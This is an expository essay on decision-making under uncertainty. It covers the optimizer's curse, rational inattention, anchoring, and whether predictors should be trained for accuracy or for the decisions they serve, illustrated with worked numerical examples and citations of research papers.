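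A Bayesian can instead correct for this bias by shrinking each estimate towards her prior before comparing them. If she has good reason to think that both options are worthless, an estimate of +1 should hardly change her view. Her posterior expectation for the option she picks already allows for luck, so picking the highest one doesn't bias it. But this works only if her prior is about right, whereas the double estimator needs no prior.

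Engineers have often applied van Hasselt's idea only in part. Double DQN, the usual version for neural networks, trains a single network and uses an older copy of it to evaluate the chosen action. The two share most of their training history, so they also share many of their errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, trained two sets of estimates, each used to evaluate the actions chosen by the other, as in van Hasselt's original method. Across 57 Atari games, this reduced overestimation compared with Double DQN and performed better overall. Two outputs on one network performed more reliably than two separate networks, so good play didn't require completely independent estimates.

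Other researchers avoid the maximum. QV-learning, which Xue, Kudenko and Khosla (2025), in *Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning*, combined with replay of past experience to reduce overestimation, learns the value of each situation separately and uses that in place of the best action's estimate. (Overvaluing untried options can also help a learner explore, a use of optimism that a later section discusses.)

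### When is it worth thinking further?

So far the learner has been saving data. Saving computation raises the same question about when to stop, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave an influential answer in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each computation as an action with a value:

value = expected utility of the best action after computing − expected utility of the best action now − cost of computing.

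Suppose a commuter knows that the bridge takes 40 minutes. She thinks the tunnel takes either 30 or 60, with equal chance, so she expects it to take 45 and plans to use the bridge. Working out the tunnel time from traffic reports would take her 3 minutes. Half the time she would switch to the tunnel and save 10 minutes, so the calculation has an expected saving of 5 minutes, or 2 after subtracting the time it takes. If the tunnel took either 45 or 60 minutes, the calculation could not change her decision and would save no time.

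Her goals determine whether she does the calculation, but they don't bias its result. Before she starts, her expected time for the tunnel after the calculation is still 45 minutes, but the expected time of the route she will choose falls from 40 minutes to 35. The arithmetic is the same as in the optimizer's curse, where the expected maximum of two revised estimates was higher than either option's value. The commuter's gain is real because the traffic reports are correct, whereas the 0.5 in the earlier example was an illusion because the estimates contained only noise. A learner that mistakes noise for information will therefore overestimate both the value of the option it chooses and the benefit of thinking about the choice.

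Working out the exact value of a computation can take more computation than it saves. Russell and Wefald therefore used approximations, such as assuming that the learner will act immediately after the next step, which can make the learner stop too soon. Suppose the tunnel takes 30 minutes if two stretches of road are both clear and 60 otherwise, and each stretch is independently clear with a probability of 60%. Checking one stretch can never bring the tunnel's expected time below 42 minutes, so it seems pointless when the other route takes 40. But checking both would save the commuter 10 minutes on 36% of days. If she stops too soon, her credence about the tunnel will still be accurate, but she will miss a faster route.

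The Bayesian guarantee is also less secure for computation than for data. An ideal Bayesian already knows the result of every calculation, so she never learns from one. A limited learner has to treat the result as new evidence, which requires sensible credences about what the calculation will show. These are easy to assign for a remote digit of π, where each possible value can get 10%, but much harder for the output of a complicated climate model. If her estimates tend to fall as she thinks longer, and she does not allow for this, her beliefs will depend on when she stops.

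### Choosing what to notice

The economist Christopher Sims applied a similar idea to attention. In *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), he assumed that people have a limited capacity to take in information, measured by how much the information reduces their uncertainty. Within that limit they can choose any signal about the world, so their goals determine what they notice. Later models often replace the limit with a penalty for each unit of information.

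Suppose officials start with a 10% credence in a flood. Evacuating costs 1 unit, staying during a flood costs B, and information also costs 1 unit per nat (about 1.44 bits, where a bit is what you learn from one toss of a fair coin). If they pay for any information, their best signal has two possible results, one that makes them leave and one that makes them stay. Write q1 for their credence in a flood after the alarming result and q0 for their credence after the reassuring one. The best signal satisfies

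q1/q0 = e^(B − 1) and (1 − q1)/(1 − q0) = e^(−1).

The table gives the solutions for three sets of officials who differ only in how much they stand to lose.

| Cost of staying during a flood | Credence after reassurance | Credence after alarm | Chance of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% (they buy no information) | – | – |
| 4 | 3.2% | 64% | 11% |
| 8 | 0.06% | 63% | 16% |

Officials with little to lose don't find out anything. Those with the most to lose want to be almost certain of safety before they stay, and they accept more false alarms to get that certainty. On the same night, the three groups may hold very different credences. But in every row the credences average 10%, and when the officials in the second row say 64%, a flood comes 64% of the time. The officials' goals have affected how much they know and what they know about, but haven't biased their beliefs.

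Rational inattention therefore explains ignorance better than it explains bias. The theory counts the effort of getting information but not of using it, and it assumes that people know exactly how their signal works and update on it perfectly. A person who chose a sensitive alarm because she feared floods, and later forgot how sensitive it was, would violate this assumption and take each alarm too seriously.

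### Imagining disasters first

Goals can also determine which possibilities come to mind. A person who evaluates an action by imagining a few outcomes may miss the one that matters most. In *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) use the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, where survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of minus a billion. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would have to imagine 51 to be 99.99% sure of refusing to play. She would have to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of thinking of a one-in-a-million disaster.

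Their alternative is utility-weighted sampling. An outcome comes to mind with a probability proportional to

its probability × its extremity,

where extremity is how far its utility is from a reference point, such as the average outcome. To correct for this, the person gives each imagined outcome a weight of one over its extremity, then divides by the sum of the weights. In Russian roulette, death then comes to mind first more than 99.99% of the time, so one sample is enough.

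Suppose an event has a 10% probability and is nine times as extreme as the alternative. It comes to mind half the time, the same distortion as in the forecaster whose errors counted nine times as much when a flood came. The correction removes this distortion completely only with many samples, so the person's estimate of how often the event happens depends on how many outcomes she imagines.

| Outcomes imagined | Average estimate for an event with a probability of 10% |
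|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 10 | 12% |

A person who draws a single sample has no others to weigh it against, so the correction does nothing. In Russian roulette, someone who imagines a single outcome makes the right choice but thinks the game is about six times as bad as it is. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because the method makes estimates of utility less variable. As the number of samples s grows, the squared bias falls roughly as 1/s² but the variance only as 1/s, so reducing the variance usually matters more for good decisions.

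Even with one sample, the person can avoid bias in her estimate of the event's frequency. The average extremity in the example is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. If she remembered this figure, she could score the rare event as 1.8/9 = 0.2 whenever it came to mind and as 0 otherwise, and her estimates would average exactly 10%. Each estimate would still be too rough to rely on alone, but she could average them over time. So a learner can imagine disasters more often than they happen and still keep unbiased records of their frequency, provided it stores one more number.

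### Evidence from people

Lieder and colleagues tested whether people overestimate extreme events by asking 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, two of which were attention checks. Accurate answers earned a bonus of up to $2. Participants also rated each event's extremity from 0 to 100. After excluding 22 people who failed an attention check, the researchers found that people tended to overestimate more extreme events more, with a rank correlation of 0.46. People overestimated murders by a factor of 159 and fatal accidents by a factor of 35, but underestimated by 52% how many people had moved home.

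The more extreme events were also rarer, with a correlation of −0.67, and people tend to overestimate rare events because they guess closer to the middle when they are uncertain. Lieder and colleagues therefore turned to experiments by Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2014), which kept frequency constant. Participants repeatedly chose between doors that gave or took away points. One door always gave 20 points and another always took away 20. A third gave 40 points or nothing, with equal chance, and a fourth took away 40 or nothing. After 288 choices, people overestimated how often they had seen the extreme outcomes compared with the equally common zeros, which neither press coverage nor rarity could explain.

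The model reproduces the direction of the effect but often exaggerates it. Fitted to people's choices with four imagined outcomes per decision, it predicts that they will estimate the frequency of winning 40 at 83% and of losing 40 at 87.5%, when both were 50%. Its predictions of choices vary in accuracy. People took the gamble on 45% of trials with gains and 35% of trials with losses, against predictions of 54% and 36%. In a second experiment, Madan and colleagues added 40 points to every outcome, making the extremes 0 and 80. People then took the better gamble 55% of the time and the worse one 14% of the time, against predictions of 60% and 31%.

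The number of samples is also flexible. Four samples fitted these experiments best, but ten fitted a separate contest in which researchers predicted people's choices between gambles. In that contest, the model had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.084 for standard prospect theory, a leading account of how people weigh risks. A version of prospect theory with added randomness had a lower error than both, at 0.012. These results make utility-weighted sampling plausible but don't show that people's minds use it.

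A more general objection is that showing a bias would be optimal doesn't explain how anyone came to have it. The best way of sampling depends on how common and how extreme different outcomes are, and evolution or learning based on limited experience can produce sampling that doesn't match them. Someone whose sampling suited a dangerous environment could keep imagining disasters too often after moving to a safe one.

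### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a starting number. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

In *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman explained anchoring as a sensible way to save time. In their account, a person starts at the anchor and adjusts her guess in small steps, stopping when the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the time another step would take. Suppose her first guess is 40 too low, each step halves the gap, and she loses 1 point for each unit of error that remains. If she also loses 4 points per step, she will take three steps and end up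 5 too low. If she loses 12 points per step, she will take only one and end up 20 too low. Her goals determine how far she adjusts, but the direction of her error depends on the anchor.

In a companion study, the same group varied the penalties for time and error separately, while letting people take as long as they liked over their estimates. In two experiments, people adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher, whether they had produced the anchor themselves or the researchers had supplied it. This supports the idea that people decide how far to adjust by weighing effort against accuracy, but it doesn't explain why anyone would start from a number on a wheel.

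It also doesn't explain why people don't correct for stopping early. If the guesser in the example knew that each step halved the gap, she could calculate the remaining gap from her last step and close it at once. A person who can predict which way more thought would move her estimate should already move it that way, but anchored people apparently don't. They may not know how large the remaining gap is, or working it out may take more effort than they think it is worth.

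## Should a predictor be trained for accuracy or for the decision it serves?

Training a predictor for accuracy usually leads to better decisions than training it for the decision itself when its model class contains the true pattern or comes close to it. When no model in the class comes close, training for the decision can work better, but the predictions may then be useless for anything else.

Separate training fits the predictor for accuracy first, then chooses the decision from its output. Integrated training, which computer scientists often call decision-focused learning, fits the predictor directly to lower the cost of the decisions it leads to. Let θ stand for the predictor's adjustable parameters, p_θ(z) for the probability it gives to an outcome z, and c(w, z) for the cost of decision w if z happens. Let w_θ be the decision that would be cheapest on average if θ were correct. Given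 past outcomes z₁ to zₙ, separate training chooses the θ that maximises

Σ ln p_θ(zᵢ),

while integrated training chooses the θ that minimises

Σ c(w_θ, zᵢ).

Both methods then take the decision w_θ, so they differ only in how they choose θ.

### Perfect decisions from wrong beliefs

A factory has three machines, A, B and C, which will fail this month with probabilities of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9. A failure costs €10,000 and a repair that prevents it costs €2,000, so the manager should repair any machine whose probability of failure is above 0.2, which means B and C. The table compares the regret of two predictors, based on the expected cost of repairs and failures.

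| Predictor | Predictions for A, B and C | Regret if a repair costs €2,000 | Regret if a repair costs €5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the decision | 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 | €0 | €4,000 |
| Fitted for accuracy | 0.05, 0.19, 0.9 | €1,000 | €0 |

The decision-fitted predictor leads to the right decision for every machine at the original price, although its squared error is 35 times that of the accurate predictor. The accurate predictor's only error is small, but it puts B on the wrong side of the threshold. If the price of a repair rises to €5,000, repair pays only when the probability of failure is above 0.5. The decision-fitted predictor then leaves C, the worst machine, unrepaired. It also wouldn't help a manager who has time for only one repair choose between B and C, because it gives them the same prediction.

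Integrated training does not penalize the error in the 0.25 for C. The cost of a decision is a proper score, since no report leads to better decisions on average than an honest one, but every report above 0.2 leads to the same repair and therefore gets the same score. The Brier and logarithmic scores distinguish between those reports, so separate training keeps information that this month's decision doesn't need.

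### Training through an optimisation problem

Most learning methods adjust a predictor in small steps that reduce its loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, worked out how to do this when judging a prediction requires solving an optimisation problem, such as finding the shortest route. Their method covers decisions with a cost of c·w, where w lists how much of each option the decision uses and c lists what each option costs. The predictor only needs to estimate average costs in these problems, but other problems can require a whole probability distribution, as Qi, Grigas and Shen (2021) explain in *Integrated Conditional Estimation-Optimization*.

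Let w*(c) be the cheapest decision when the costs are c. If the predictor gives ĉ and the real costs turn out to be c, the "smart predict, then optimize" (SPO) loss is

c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

The decision loss is how much worse the chosen decision turns out than the best one. Suppose a commuter's predictor gives 40 minutes for the bridge and 45 for the tunnel, and the real times are 40 and 30. She takes the bridge and loses 10 minutes. If the predictor had given 44 for the tunnel, she would still have taken the bridge, and the loss would still be 10. It drops to zero only when the tunnel prediction falls below 40. Because a small change in the prediction leaves the loss the same, the loss doesn't show which way to adjust a learner that is trained in small steps.

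Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore built a smoother substitute, called SPO+, in three steps. They began by comparing all possible decisions, not just the one that looks best under the prediction, with a penalty of α times how much worse each decision looks. With a large enough α, this gives the same loss as before for problems such as finding a route. They then fixed α at 2. Finally, they replaced the lowest predicted cost with the predicted cost of the decision that was really best, which can't be lower. The result is

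max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c).

SPO+ is never smaller than the SPO loss, so a predictor with zero SPO+ loss makes perfect decisions. SPO+ is also convex in the predictions, so it has no suboptimal local minima where a learner could get stuck.

To make one adjustment, the learner solves the problem for the costs 2ĉ − c and compares the answer with the decision that was really best. It raises the predicted cost of the former and lowers that of the latter. For the commuter, 2ĉ − c gives 40 minutes for the bridge and 60 for the tunnel, which favours the bridge, although the tunnel was really faster. If each adjustment is two minutes, the predictions for the two routes go from 40 and 45 to 42 and 43, then 44 and 41, then 46 and 39, where they stop. The commuter now takes the tunnel. But the bridge prediction, which was exactly right, has become six minutes too high. Separate training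 would have left it alone. (In a real model, the learner changes the parameters behind the predictions, which affects its predictions for other days too.)

Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that a learner that fully knows the probabilities and has no limit on its model makes the best decisions by minimising SPO+, if costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends the guarantee to limited data.

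Machine failures don't meet the symmetry condition, since a machine either fails or doesn't. If the factory trains on individual failures and uses the prediction that minimises SPO+, it will repair a machine only when the probability of failure is above 0.5, whatever a repair costs. Even with unlimited data, it would leave machine B unrepaired at the original price. Minimising the SPO loss itself would avoid this mistake, but is much harder.

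### When the model is right

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that separate training, which fits the predictor for accuracy before optimizing the decision, outperforms integrated training when the model class is well-specified and there is enough data. This holds even though integrated training aims directly at what the decision-maker cares about. Both methods' regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, but separate training has stochastically smaller regret, meaning that in the large-sample limit it is never more likely than integrated training to exceed any given level of regret.

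The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and that costs and decisions respond smoothly to the parameters. It also assumes that a single setting of the parameters is best, which rules out most large neural networks. Versions of the theorem cover decisions with constraints and decisions that depend on information about each case.

A café deciding how many trays of pastries to order shows why accuracy helps. Each tray short costs €5 and each tray left over costs €1, so the café should order enough to meet demand on five days out of six. Suppose demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 trays and a standard deviation of 1, and the café knows only the standard deviation. The best order is the mean plus 0.97 trays.

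Separate training estimates the mean by averaging past demand. Integrated training picks the order that would have cost least on past days. Raising the order slightly saves money on each day when demand was higher and loses money on every other day, so this method uses only the number of days when demand was above or below the order, not how far above or below it was. Its estimate of the mean has about 2.2 times the variance of separate training's, which is equivalent to discarding more than half the data.

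Near the best order, regret is about €0.75 times the squared error in trays. With 100 days of data, separate training loses 0.75 cents a day on average, and integrated training loses 1.67 cents. The same reasoning applies to other smooth problems, where lower variance in the parameter estimates means lower regret. Separate training usually uses maximum likelihood, and by the Cramér–Rao bound, no standard method has lower variance in large samples.

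The gap can be wider for linear problems such as choosing a route. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, found that regret can shrink at a faster rate under separate training than under integrated training, so the relative advantage of separate training keeps growing with more data. In their simplest example, a learner sees a signal x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and chooses a number z between −1 and 1. Its loss is z times y, where y is x plus noise. It should choose 1 when x is negative and −1 when x is positive, but it has to learn where to switch. Separate training uses every observed y to estimate the switching point, whereas integrated training can't distinguish between two switching points if no past signal fell between them.

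Hu and colleagues compared separate and integrated training in simulations with 32 to 2,048 observations. At the rates they measured, ten times as much data cuts regret by a factor of about 10 with separate training, but by a factor of less than 5 with integrated training.

Their general result depends on how often two decisions are nearly tied. Suppose the chance that the best decision beats the next best by less than δ is at most proportional to δ^α. (This α has nothing to do with the penalty in SPO+.) Apart from logarithmic factors, the guaranteed rates are then

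n^(−(1 + α)/2) for separate training,

n^(−(1 + α)/(2 + α)) for integrated training.

With α = 1, as in the example, these rates are 1/n and 1/n^(2/3). If near-ties can be arbitrarily common, α is 0 and both rates are 1/√n. The result requires a well-specified class of limited complexity, in which a predictor that is accurate on average can't be far off in particular cases.

### When the model is wrong

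When the model is misspecified, more data generally does not reduce either method's regret to zero. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that each method's regret settles at a fixed level, and that the level for integrated training is never higher than for separate training. With unlimited data, integrated training finds the parameters that lead to the best decisions, while separate training finds those with the best logarithmic score, which may lead to worse decisions.

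They tested this on ordering and portfolio problems. In one ordering problem, a shortage cost 5 per unit and a surplus 1, as in the café, and they deliberately gave the model the wrong standard deviation for some products. For one product they used 5 instead of the true value of 1. If the café made that mistake, separate training would correctly estimate a mean demand of 3 trays, but the café would then order 7.8 trays instead of 4. This would cost €4.84 a day, compared with €1.50 for the best order. With integrated training the café would order 4 trays, but only because the model estimated a mean demand of −0.87 trays.

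That estimate works only for the costs it was fitted to. If leftover trays also cost €5, the best order equals the mean. With the separately trained predictor, the café would then order exactly 3 trays, because the standard deviation no longer affects the order. With the integrated predictor, it would order none until it retrained the predictor. So even when the model is misspecified, the more accurate predictor can be better if costs change.

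In the experiments, the methods ranked as the theorems predict when samples were large, and Elmachtoub and colleagues saw similar trends in smaller samples. They also compared a method that skips the predictor and picks the decision that would have worked best on past data. In theory, this method does worst of the three when the model is right and best when the model is wrong. For the café, with one product and one unknown, it gives the same order as integrated training. One reason to train a bad model for decisions instead of dropping it is that a model can adapt its decisions to new information about each case. Another, which Hu and colleagues mention, is that decisions made through a model automatically respect constraints, such as that a route must be connected.

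### When the model is slightly wrong

Read literally, these theorems imply that the better method switches as soon as a model is wrong by any amount. Since nearly every model is slightly wrong, that would make the result for well-specified models almost irrelevant. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, replaced the sharp switch with a gradual one by splitting regret into three parts:

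regret ≈ fixed part + (noise)/√n + (other noise)/n.

The fixed part comes from misspecification and is never larger for integrated training than for separate training. The middle part is zero for integrated training, which settles where the decision loss is lowest, because small errors in the parameters hardly change the loss near its minimum. Separate training may settle away from that minimum, where the same errors can change the loss more. But if the model is nearly right, the last part can be smaller for separate training. When the first two parts are small enough, separate training can therefore do better overall, especially at avoiding very large regrets.

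In the café example, the better method depends on the amount of data. Suppose the café assumes a standard deviation that is too high by a fraction e. Separate training's average regret is then about 0.75(1/n + (0.97e)²), while integrated training's is still 0.75 × 2.2/n. Separate training therefore has the lower regret only when n is below about 1.3/e².

| Error in the assumed standard deviation | Days of data before integrated training does better |
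|---|---|
| 1% | about 13,000 |
| 5% | about 520 |
| 10% | about 130 |
| 20% | about 30 |

Choosing the wrong method near these points costs little. With a 10% error and 130 days of data, both methods lose about 1.3 cents a day, compared with €1.50 in costs that no order could avoid.

More data favours integrated training only if the model stays the same. A café with 13,000 days of data could also estimate the standard deviation, which would make the model well-specified and separate training the better choice again.

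### What happens in tests

Hu and colleagues tested this trade-off on the harder problem of finding the lowest-cost route across a grid of 40 roads. Each road's cost depended on five observed features through a complicated formula. They gave each method between 50 and 1,000 training examples and repeated the test 50 times. For integrated training, they used SPO+ as a substitute for the actual cost of the decisions, which they couldn't feasibly minimise.

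When the model had the right form, separate training did better. When the model was restricted to straight-line relationships, SPO+ did better, though its decisions could still be poor. With a flexible model that could approximate the true formula, separate training again did better and nearly matched the correct model. This supports improving a bad model before training it for one decision. But when the flexible model had more than 500 training examples, Hu and colleagues had to minimise SPO+ by an approximate method, which may partly explain why SPO+ did worse there.

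Training a simple model for the decision can work better than using a more flexible model. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's own route-finding tests, a linear model trained with SPO+ beat a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, even when the true costs were far from linear. The benefit of SPO+ generally grew as the linear model became a worse match for the true costs.

Small errors in predicted costs can make a learner choose a completely different route, so Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, trained predictors through a decision rule that allows for such errors. In transport and portfolio problems, their method made decisions at least about as good as those from SPO+ and least-squares prediction, although its predictions were often less accurate. Its advantage was clearest with few examples, many decision variables and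 badly misspecified models. The method differs from least squares in both its training and its decision rule, so that comparison doesn't show how much the training helped by itself. Tan and colleagues also tried training with SPO+ and allowing for errors only afterwards, when making decisions. This did no better than their method and sometimes worse, which suggests training should use the decision rule the learner will later follow.

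Integrated training also takes more computation. A learner using SPO+ must solve an optimisation problem for every example on every pass through the data, so 100 passes through 1,000 examples require 100,000 solutions. Separate training can use ordinary prediction software and solves the problem only when someone needs a decision. For problems with more complicated costs, Qi and colleagues found that constraints often leave flat regions where learning gets stuck. They made training easier by replacing the exact solution with a smooth approximation.

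### Choosing without knowing how wrong the model is

A practitioner rarely knows how misspecified her model is, but she can compare separate and integrated training on past cases that she kept out of training. She should judge them by how good the resulting decisions are, not by how accurate the predictions are. If integrated training does clearly better, the model is probably missing something that matters for this decision. It then makes sense to try a more flexible model or add the missing information, and repeat the comparison. If the gap disappears, she can use separate training and keep predictions that also serve other purposes.

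A tie is harder to interpret, because the model may be right or may be wrong in ways that don't affect this decision. The test also can't show what will happen after costs or constraints change, unless she reruns it with the new ones. When such changes are likely, or when other people will use the predictions, she has good reason to accept slightly worse decisions now to get an accurate predictor.

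Integrated training is most useful when the decision is stable and the model has to stay simple, for instance because people need to understand how it works. Even then, she can train partly for accuracy by minimising a weighted mixture of decision loss and squared prediction error, as Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest. In the factory, some weight on accuracy would push up the predictor's 0.25 for machine C, which no repair decision at the original price could do. She would still have to choose the weight, and unless it is entirely on accuracy, she shouldn't assume that the output is a credence.

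## Can one set of predictions serve every goal?

One set of predictions can serve every goal if it gives the true probabilities. Imperfect predictions can still serve many users at once if the errors don't follow a pattern those users could have exploited. Ensuring this usually takes more data and computation than training a predictor for a single purpose.

### Accuracy as an average over decisions

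Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, describes Alice deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If she carries it, she loses 1 unit of utility if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The wrong choice therefore loses her 3 more units than the right one if it rains, and 2 more if it doesn't, so she should carry the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 2/5. Dividing these extra losses by 5 gives 3/5 and 2/5. Any choice between two options that depends on one event can be rescaled in this way. If the threshold for acting is q, the extra loss is 1 − q for failing to act when the event happens and q for acting when it doesn't.

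Now suppose Alice doesn't know which decision she will face, and the possible thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. She will act on a credence x. If it rains, she will have made a mistake wherever the threshold was above x, at an average cost of

∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) dq = (1 − x)²/2.

If it stays dry, her mistakes are the decisions with thresholds below x, and they cost

∫₀ˣ q dq = x²/2.

These losses are exactly half the Brier score. The error is squared because a larger error leads to more wrong decisions and worse ones. If the true chance of rain is 20% and Alice uses 30%, she makes the wrong decision only when the threshold lies between 20% and 30%. That happens in a tenth of cases, with an average loss of 0.05, so the error adds 0.005, or 0.1²/2, to her expected loss.

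Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that this works for proper scoring rules in general. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, each one is an average of the costs of simple decisions, with a weight m(q) on each threshold:

∫ₓ¹ (1 − q)m(q) dq if the event happens,

∫₀ˣ q·m(q) dq if it doesn't.

The weight combines how likely a decision with that threshold is and how much is at stake in it. The lopsided flood score in the table comes from the section on importance weights.

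| Weight on threshold q | Resulting score | Decisions that count most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | half the Brier score | all equally |
| 1/(q(1 − q)) | logarithmic score | those with thresholds near 0 or 1 |
| 1/(2q² − 2q + 1)^(3/2) | spherical score | those with thresholds near 0.5 |
| 12(1 − q)² | lopsided flood score | those with low thresholds |

If every threshold has some weight, only the honest report is best. A single decision puts all the weight on one threshold, so the factory's repair costs were the same for a prediction of 0.25 as for one of 0.9.

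### A practical reason to value accuracy

Levinstein uses this result to answer an awkward question for epistemic utility theorists, which is why a score should be proper. Their arguments need a proper score, but closeness to the truth doesn't seem to require one. Suppose someone will draw a ball from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. If we add up the distance of each credence from the truth, a person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour is off by 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person with a credence of 0 in all three is off by only 1, although she is certain that no ball will be drawn.

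Levinstein starts from practical value instead. An agent who will have to act on her credence, but doesn't yet know in which decision, can work out how much she expects to lose by holding it. This expected loss is always a proper score, and if she can't rule out any threshold for acting, only the honest report is best under that score. So she has a practical reason to want accurate credences, and she can judge them without referring to any particular decision.

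How a person scores her predictions reflects the decisions she expects to make. A homeowner will buy very different insurance if the yearly chance of a fire is 1% than if it is 0.01%, but she has no use for the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. Someone planning a picnic may care only whether rain is more likely than not. The two will disagree about which errors are serious, but neither has a reason to hold a credence that her evidence doesn't support.

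The argument depends on the agent's uncertainty about which thresholds she will face. If she is sure that none will fall between 60% and 90%, she loses nothing by confusing those credences. Levinstein also assumes that her credence doesn't affect the event, which was false for the forecast of a bank run, and that she gets no benefit, such as comfort, from the belief itself. Under these assumptions, he shows that even someone who cares only about results should usually want a predictor that is corrected for accuracy.

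### Taking a forecast at face value

Forecasts with a good Brier score serve users well on average, but they can serve a particular user badly. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that works as follows. In a town where it rains on 50 days out of 100, a forecaster always gives the chance of rain as either 0% or 100%, and she is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry ones. Her average Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every day. A stallholder loses €1 if she covers her goods on a dry day and €9 if she leaves them uncovered on a wet one, so she should cover them whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If she follows the forecasts, she leaves her goods uncovered on 10 wet days and covers them needlessly on 10 dry ones, losing €100 in total. With a forecast of 50% every day, she would always cover them and lose only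 €50.

Choosing a different score wouldn't solve this. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any bounded proper score, a forecaster can do as well as the constant forecast on that score and much worse than it on another, so some users would lose by trusting her forecasts.

Calibration does protect the stallholder. Take all the days on which a calibrated forecaster says p. It rains on a fraction p of them, so the average cost of any action on those days is

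p × (its cost if it rains) + (1 − p) × (its cost if it doesn't).

A user who believed the forecast would do the same sum. The action that looks best to her is therefore the best single action for those days, whatever her losses are, and she knows in advance how much she will lose on average. If the forecaster above said 80% and 20% instead of 100% and 0%, the stallholder would cover her goods every day and lose €50. A hiker who stays at home when rain is more likely than not would still make the right choice 80% of the time.

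The protection weakens gradually as calibration gets worse. Kleinberg and colleagues measure calibration error by comparing how many events each forecast probability implied with how many occurred, then adding up the gaps. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, a user who trusts the forecasts does worse than the best fixed action by at most four times this total.

A calibrated forecast can be uninformative, like the constant 50%, and it can ignore something its user could have noticed. The learner in the earlier example forecasts 40% every day, although it rains on 20% of days with an east wind and 60% of days with a west wind. A hiker who trusts it goes out every day and gets wet on 40% of them. If she ignored the forecast and stayed in when the wind came from the west, she would choose wrongly on only 30% of days.

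### Training once for many losses

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, asked for a predictor that would leave the hiker no reason to do this, whatever her losses. An omnipredictor is defined for a family of losses and a class of simple rules that turn what is known about a case into an action. It lets every user whose loss is in the family do almost as well as she would with the best rule in the class for that loss. She only has to adjust each prediction according to her loss, essentially as she would if the predictions were true probabilities, without going back to the data.

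Ordinary training doesn't produce one set of predictions that serves every goal. In one of Gopalan and colleagues' examples, each case has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the chance of the event is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A user with a threshold of 50% should act when x₁ is greater than x₂, while one with a threshold of 20% should act when x₁ is greater than a quarter of x₂. The boundaries of these two rules are different straight lines. A linear model trained for one user ranks the cases in the wrong order for the other, and rescaling its output can't correct the order. An omnipredictor can do about as well as the best line for each user, but it can't itself be a linear model. It avoids the conflict between goals by being more complex than the rules it is compared with.

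The method relies on multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced to protect groups of people from discrimination. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated overall and within each of a large collection of groups. Gopalan and colleagues restate this in terms of covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. They sort cases into cells, with one prediction for each cell. For each rule in the class, they take the absolute value of the covariance between the rule's output and the event within each cell, then average across cells. The predictor is multicalibrated to within α if this average is at most α for every rule.

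The learner that always predicts 40% has all days in one cell. Suppose a rule gives 1 when the wind is in the west and 0 otherwise. A west wind and rain occur together on 30% of days, so the rule's covariance with rain is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. If the learner splits the cell by wind and predicts 60% for days with a west wind and 20% for the rest, the covariance inside each new cell is zero.

The algorithm starts with few cells. It repeatedly looks for a rule that covaries with the outcome within some cell by more than the tolerance α, and uses that rule to split the cell. When it can't find another, it stops and predicts the average outcome in each cell. It never uses any user's losses. The search needs only a weak learner, a procedure that finds a rule slightly better than guessing whenever some rule in the class is clearly better. The running time grows as a power of 1/α.

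Gopalan and colleagues prove that a user of the finished predictor loses at most

2αB + ε

more than she would with the best rule in the class. B is the most that her loss can change per unit of change in her action, and ε is a small allowance that most common losses don't need. For the hiker, B is 1, so an α of 0.1 guarantees that she loses at most 0.2 by trusting the constant forecast. She actually loses 0.1, the difference between 40% and 30%.

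The guarantee covers convex losses, for which the loss from the average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses. Examples are squared error, absolute error, logarithmic loss and losses that weight false alarms and misses differently. For any cell and any rule in the class, the proof replaces the rule's actions with two, its average action on wet days and its average action on dry days. Doing this in practice would require knowing the weather, but with a convex loss it cannot increase the average loss. Low covariance means that the two averages are nearly equal, so replacing both with the rule's overall average adds little loss. That leaves one fixed action for the whole cell, and a user who believes the prediction has already chosen the best fixed action.

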